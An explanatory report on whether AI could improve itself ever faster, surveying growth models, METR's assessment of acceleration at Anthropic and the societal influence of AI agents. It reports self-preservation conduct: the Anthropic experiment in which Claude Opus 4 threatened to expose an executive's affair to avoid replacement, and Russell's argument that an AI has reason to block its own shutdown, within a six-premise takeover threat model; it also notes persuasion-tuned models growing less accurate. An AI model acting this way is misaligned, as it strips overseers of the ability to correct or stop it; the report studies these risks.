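Researchers can estimate λ/β from historical data. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled twelve times while effort doubled ten times, the ratio would be 1.2.

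In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton and OpenAI's Pachocki, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this ratio in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Other estimates are lower. One study found 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean that progress slows down.

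These figures describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's present contribution is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any more people or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and reason roughly as follows:

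1. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficient algorithms.
2. The efficiency of algorithms and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, and 15% more efficient algorithms take about 15% more research effort.
3. Each point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort, or it will not be enough to produce the next point.

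The best available estimate is that each point adds about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period. But 9% is an average, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing.

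Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the assumption that more researchers can always make up for worse ones. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of this work it does per unit of computing power. Progress is limited by the tasks that still need people if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers does not grow. Progress can keep speeding up only if the returns are above 1 for both.

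Tadepalli's central estimate of returns for efficiency is 1.07, barely above that threshold, because the efficiency of AI at fixed tasks has doubled about 1.33 times a year and the number of researchers about 1.24 times. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the growth of METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

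Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. The model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to investigate, which would favour an explosion. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could prevent one.

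Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues, because a self-improvement loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough if recent trends continue.

### When experiments need chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and the tests need computing power. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million artificial researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

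Suppose, in the growth model, that each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and that the supply of chips does not grow. Extra researchers then add nothing, so L is in effect constant and the exponent falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β. With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it drops from 1.1 to 0.5, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last instead of 7% less time.

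Better thinking might make up for a shortage of computing power, since a researcher can learn more from one well-chosen experiment than from ten careless ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, thinking is a good substitute, so limited computing power need not stop an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounts for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest training runs, thinking can hardly replace computing power at all.

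The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. But Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If this pattern is inherent, better algorithms will eventually be of little use without more chips. But it may instead result from how researchers have worked. While computing power grew every year, they had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods.

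Training time, like chips, could hold up the loop. A training run can take three months or more, however skilled its designers are. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model with post-training. Companies can also use the income from better AI to buy more chips. This creates a second loop, but it is slower because factories and power stations take years to build.

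### The proportionality thesis and its critics

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise missing from Good's argument, amounts to a claim about the exponent. If a gain in a designer's intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the intelligence of what it designs, and every generation takes the same time, intelligence grows exponentially. Chalmers thought the gains might well be more than proportional. He argued that Turing's design ability was not so different from an average person's, but that this small difference led to the computer.

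Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportional through many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and Chalmers himself had listed diminishing returns and a weak link between intelligence and design ability as ways the thesis might fail.

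Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He says that a claim that machines will soon exceed people by as much as people exceed mice needs very good evidence. He also points out that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not change this trend, because the problems themselves get harder.

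Jones's equation already includes this difficulty as β, and progress can still accelerate if the extra labour outweighs it. The example of chips suggests that it may. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Keeping this up required research effort to grow 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, so the returns to research were around 5, far above the threshold of 1. This doesn't show that software will behave the same way, and chips are now running into physical limits. But progress can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity if the results of the research supply more researchers.

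Cunningham and colleagues describe more direct evidence of diminishing returns for AI agents, from an experiment in which METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars, while money spent on human researchers continued to produce results. However, these agents could not improve themselves during the experiment, and in a real self-improvement loop a better agent would take over.

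Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow step could be experiments, long training runs or decisions that need a person. Such a bottleneck limits the speed-up but does not rule out a large one. Research that ran ten times faster for two years would produce twenty years of progress at the earlier pace.

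Thorstad's remaining objection is that computers have become exponentially more powerful while their performance has improved only linearly. Chess programs, for example, have gained a roughly constant number of rating points per year. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which sounds absurd. Ord's discussion of rating scales offers a reply. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and an advantage of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every four years. Its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds, and it is unclear which scale is right for intelligence.

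François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* makes a related argument. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet it has needed exponentially more people and money to keep advancing at a roughly constant pace. Chollet also argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. No single person could have built a modern computer from nothing, and a brain with no civilisation around it would achieve very little. On this view, a machine could not become vastly more capable just by redesigning its own mind, because its environment would limit it.

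Whether science advances linearly depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess. The efficiency of AI algorithms, at least, has a natural scale, and on that scale it has grown exponentially. The design of a mind matters as well as its environment, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a city still doesn't learn physics. An AI system also starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and a company can surround it with tools and millions of copies of itself. But Chollet's point holds for anything that nobody has written down, and an AI system that needs new facts about the world can get them only as fast as experiments can be run.

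Thorstad and Chollet make a good case that machines won't rise to godlike intelligence within days. Their arguments are much weaker against the scenario Chan and colleagues discuss, in which several years of progress happen in a few months. Thorstad himself grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

### What to measure

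Rapid progress is not a reliable sign that self-improvement is speeding up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number similar to the one that describes how many people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

- a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the share of this effect that remains after testing, training and everything else that goes into the next system.
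- σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more staff or more chips make progress faster without changing R. One company could therefore advance rapidly with R well below 1, while another that had just passed 1 could show no visible change. R can fall back below 1 as the ideas in a line of research run out. If laboratories learn from one another, R may be above 1 for the whole industry even though it is below 1 for each laboratory on its own.

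Several measurements would help to tell the cases apart, and most of the data are inside AI companies:

- *Generation time.* Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report it, separately for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. If it has stopped falling, growth is unlikely to be faster than exponential for long.
- *Efficiency at a fixed level of performance.* Tadepalli finds that knowing this one growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. In the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, an explosion never happened. In those with the fastest fifth, it happened 85% of the time.
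- *Spending on people, experiments and AI researchers.* Cunningham and colleagues need these shares to calculate how fast research effort is growing, and they found almost no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.
- *How well thought can replace chips.* A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

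Even perfect data from the next few years could not show where the process would end. Whether A goes to infinity depends on its behaviour at every level, including levels nobody has reached. Returns above 1 today may fall below 1 after ten more doublings, and returns below 1 may rise after a new discovery. Liu and colleagues add that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. Suppose a system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Growth would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued forever, A would still be finite at every date.

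Real data are also noisy. In the table of doublings above, A is 4.2, 4 or 3.7 times its starting value after one year, and few measures of AI progress are accurate enough to distinguish these. Some measures can even become infinite without a large change in what AI can do. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability, but the model might still be slow to learn anything new.

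Ord therefore treats returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also consider whether returns are rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink.

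## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

For eleven weeks in 2026, Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, study internal data on whether AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

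### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

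The public estimate depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a model that gets 60% on a hard test can rank above one that gets 90% on an easy test. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

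METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It is less sure what started the acceleration in late 2025, when other factors probably played a part. A better training method, for instance, can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models.

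The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

A single large improvement could also look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models scored much higher than their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could be explained by one jump, with the pace of improvement otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models that METR included make this harder to believe, because their scores kept rising quickly. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by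 growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. If that is what happened, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

All these figures come from tasks with clear answers, and the benchmarks have fewer and fewer problems left that the best models fail. METR says the link between results on such tasks and broader abilities is uncertain.

The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which Anthropic said could help other AI developers. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague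 without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The result matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company reaches this threshold when AI makes its progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that it had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. None of the estimates is precise enough to distinguish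 1.9 from 2.

### Does eight times the code mean eight times the progress?

Anthropic's own figures for its engineers are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of this code in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of September's code contributions and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

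When AI helps researchers write more code, their research speeds up by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five for writing code and five for planning, studying results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes 5.6 days, so the researcher completes projects only 1.8 times as fast.

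This researcher would also write only 1.8 times as much code. Engineers who really produce eight times as much must be using more code in each project, perhaps to test more versions of an idea. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, allows for this with a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

- U is how many times more useful work a researcher does with AI.
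- M is how many times more code the researcher produces.
- β (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI.

If β is one half and M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. The result does not include any help that AI gives with thinking, writing or planning.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so even 2.8 times as much work from each researcher does not make research 2.8 times as fast. Kwa uses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with the same chips, the pace rises as U^0.55. The table applies both formulas to three figures for code:

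| Assumption | Code | Researcher's work | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, at face value | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Second quarter, if AI's code is 1.83 times as long-winded | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Third quarter, at face value | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The 1.83 is Kwa's rough guess from an earlier METR experiment, in which developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. The last row is the least reliable. If Anthropic counted code the same way in both quarters, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. Much of the extra code may be of little value. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a program nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Anthropic also says that eight times almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

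### Working backwards from a doubling

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast:

1. Models get better because of more training compute and because of better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
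2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, researchers' work must speed up by the square of this, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is larger, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the estimate that assumes progress is twice as fast. But each step in that estimate compounds the uncertainty of the one before. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same reasoning gives a speed-up of 1.8 times for algorithms and about 3.2 times for researchers, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The figure for researchers is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring. Anthropic's code figures therefore fit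 either a modest acceleration or a large one, depending mainly on how much of the code is useful.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Few people expected this a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Why self-reports are unreliable

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

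The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on software that the developers already knew very well, so it is a poor guide to the effect of AI now. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even just after finishing the work.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the tasks without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. METR (2026) concluded in February that developers probably gained more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

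Other methods give higher figures but have their own problems. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 records of seven colleagues working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Based on these estimates, METR (2026) found that staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used the agent. Deng treats such figures as an upper limit on the productivity gain, because people give an agent the tasks it does well and some they would otherwise have skipped.

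In a survey by METR (2026), engineers and researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An earlier Anthropic survey was even weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised its small sample, coarse questions and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

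METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids part of this problem because it measures how good the models are, rather than how fast staff feel they are working. But its estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration still depends on a judgement about what would have happened without AI, which no experiment has tested.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, which falls as prediction improves, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven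 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

This could be a sign that AI has begun to find better ways to train AI, but it could also reflect a backlog of human research. The earlier line is unusually flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described the model the company trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Such a backlog would produce a steep fall for a while even if AI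 had done none of the research.

The size of the change is also uncertain. OpenAI's test set is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this.

Even accurate figures would miss a large part of AI progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record in response and also stressed that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The capability indexes also show no change to match the one in OpenAI's record.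 METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) calls this only a hypothesis.

The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027.

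### Which work still needs people?

AI has advanced most in work where someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

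Because each model starts from the same program, the test comes close to the comparison that would reveal recursive self-improvement. It shows that newer models are much better at this kind of improvement, but not how much older models contributed to that progress, since people and more computing power contributed too. Anthropic also warns that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so we shouldn't expect real training runs to become 52 times faster.

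Agents can carry out a whole project if people define it carefully. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 total hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

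Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The sample favours the models because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could help a researcher who is stuck, but would often make things worse if it replaced one who was doing well.

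Researchers at Anthropic describe a similar division of work, although the company selected the comments it published. One said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Another had written no code for five months. A third thought that people's advantage was seeing beyond the immediate task. The researchers METR interviewed saw "signs of life" of more independent work, but METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

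Checking the work also takes people's time. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automatic reviewer now looks at every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so it cannot yet replace human review.

AI can thus do nearly all the work of turning a clear goal into working code and a test result, at least at Anthropic. People still choose the goals, decide which results to trust and approve the next model. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's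 research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the work Claude does now, but Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

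## What happens when non-human intelligences act in society?

AI systems can affect society without choosing their own goals. Someone can give an agent a goal, an email account and permission to spend money, and other people then have to deal with what it does.

### Working, deciding, trading and persuading

The most familiar way for AI to gain influence is to do work that employers would otherwise pay people for. Its effect on jobs is hard to measure. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement…* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026), so part of the American gap may have other causes.

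People also delegate decisions to AI. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Sampling catches common mistakes but easily misses rare ones. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 500 contained a serious mistake, they would find one about every six months.

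Personal agents buy things and write to people on their users' behalf. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported that subscribers who pay $20 a month have had access to them since 2 December 2026. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

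If many people shop through agents, the agents' habits will affect what sellers do. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Newer models may shop more carefully, but a market full of buyers like these would reward fast sellers over good ones, even though no customer wanted that.

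AI systems can also influence society by persuading people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Post-training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than tailoring arguments to each person produced. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and changing an opinion in an experiment is easier than changing a vote.

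### What can an AI own, sign or answer for?

The law treats companies as legal persons, so they can own property and be sued. No major country treats an AI system this way. Utah, the state with the prescribing pilot, passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Any money that an agent handles, and anything it creates, therefore belongs to a person or an organisation. In March 2025 a US appeals court ruled that American copyright requires a human author, rejecting a claim by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the only author of a picture.

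An AI can make a contract, but only for someone else. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If a shopping agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, its user may have to argue with the seller about whether the order was a mistake, but the agent owes nothing.

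An AI cannot be held liable for harm either. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026 a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. New European Union rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, much as they are for defective physical goods.

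These rules ensure there is somebody to sue, but they do not prevent an AI from controlling property in practice. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let someone set up a company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other scholars dispute this. Even without such an arrangement, an owner who approves everything an agent proposes has legal control but very little real control.

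### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell calls the danger of losing real control the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, and humans became more intelligent. Gorillas are stronger, but their survival now depends on what people decide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether people could keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

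Superior intelligence alone does not make people lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates an AI system's capability from its autonomy, its access to the world and the weakness of the safeguards around it. Filled in along these lines, the argument needs at least six premises:

1. The system is better than people at things that bring power, such as planning, hacking and persuasion.
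2. It pursues a goal over a long time, and the goal conflicts with what people want.
3. Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would help it to achieve the goal.
4. It has the opportunity, through computers, money or people who will act for it.
5. People do not notice in time, or notice and cannot stop it.
6. They cannot regain control later.

Russell uses the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee to argue for the third premise. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same argument applies to many goals, but the strength of the reason depends on the task, and a robot that will finish in two minutes would waste time by disabling its off switch.

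Some evidence suggests that goals can conflict in this way. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 language models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result is evidence that a model can act this way, but it doesn't show how often one would in real use.

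One weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that people design AI systems, test them before release and decide which ones can use a computer, while gorillas had no such control over humans. People therefore have many chances to make one of the premises false, but they may give up some of these chances. Every user who connects a bank account to an agent makes the fourth premise a little more true, and automatic approval does the same for the fifth.

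### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if no AI plans to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not function without human work. If AI does the work instead, the systems no longer depend on people's work, and people's votes and purchases have less influence over them.

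In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies pay people to make things, and people spend their wages on what they want, so businesses have to care what that is. If AI replaces most workers, less money reaches them, and businesses sell more to whoever owns the machines, or to other machines.

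People could become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI makes the economy four times as large but the workers' share falls to 20%, they receive 80 units. They can buy a third more, but their share of all spending has fallen by two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

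States depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped bring about public schools and the right to vote. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. Officials can also refuse orders or resign, so replacing them with machines removes a check on the government.

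Similarly, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can keep such an ideology in circulation, it no longer needs living followers and could do more harm before it dies out.

These changes could reinforce one another. A government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to lobby against those protections. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, so even managers who dislike handing decisions to machines have a reason to do it.

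In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs usually strike, protest or vote for parties that promise to stop the change, and people may do so before the machines arrive. Fear of AI could change what happens even if the fear is exaggerated, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička thinks the largest disruptions may come from such reactions.

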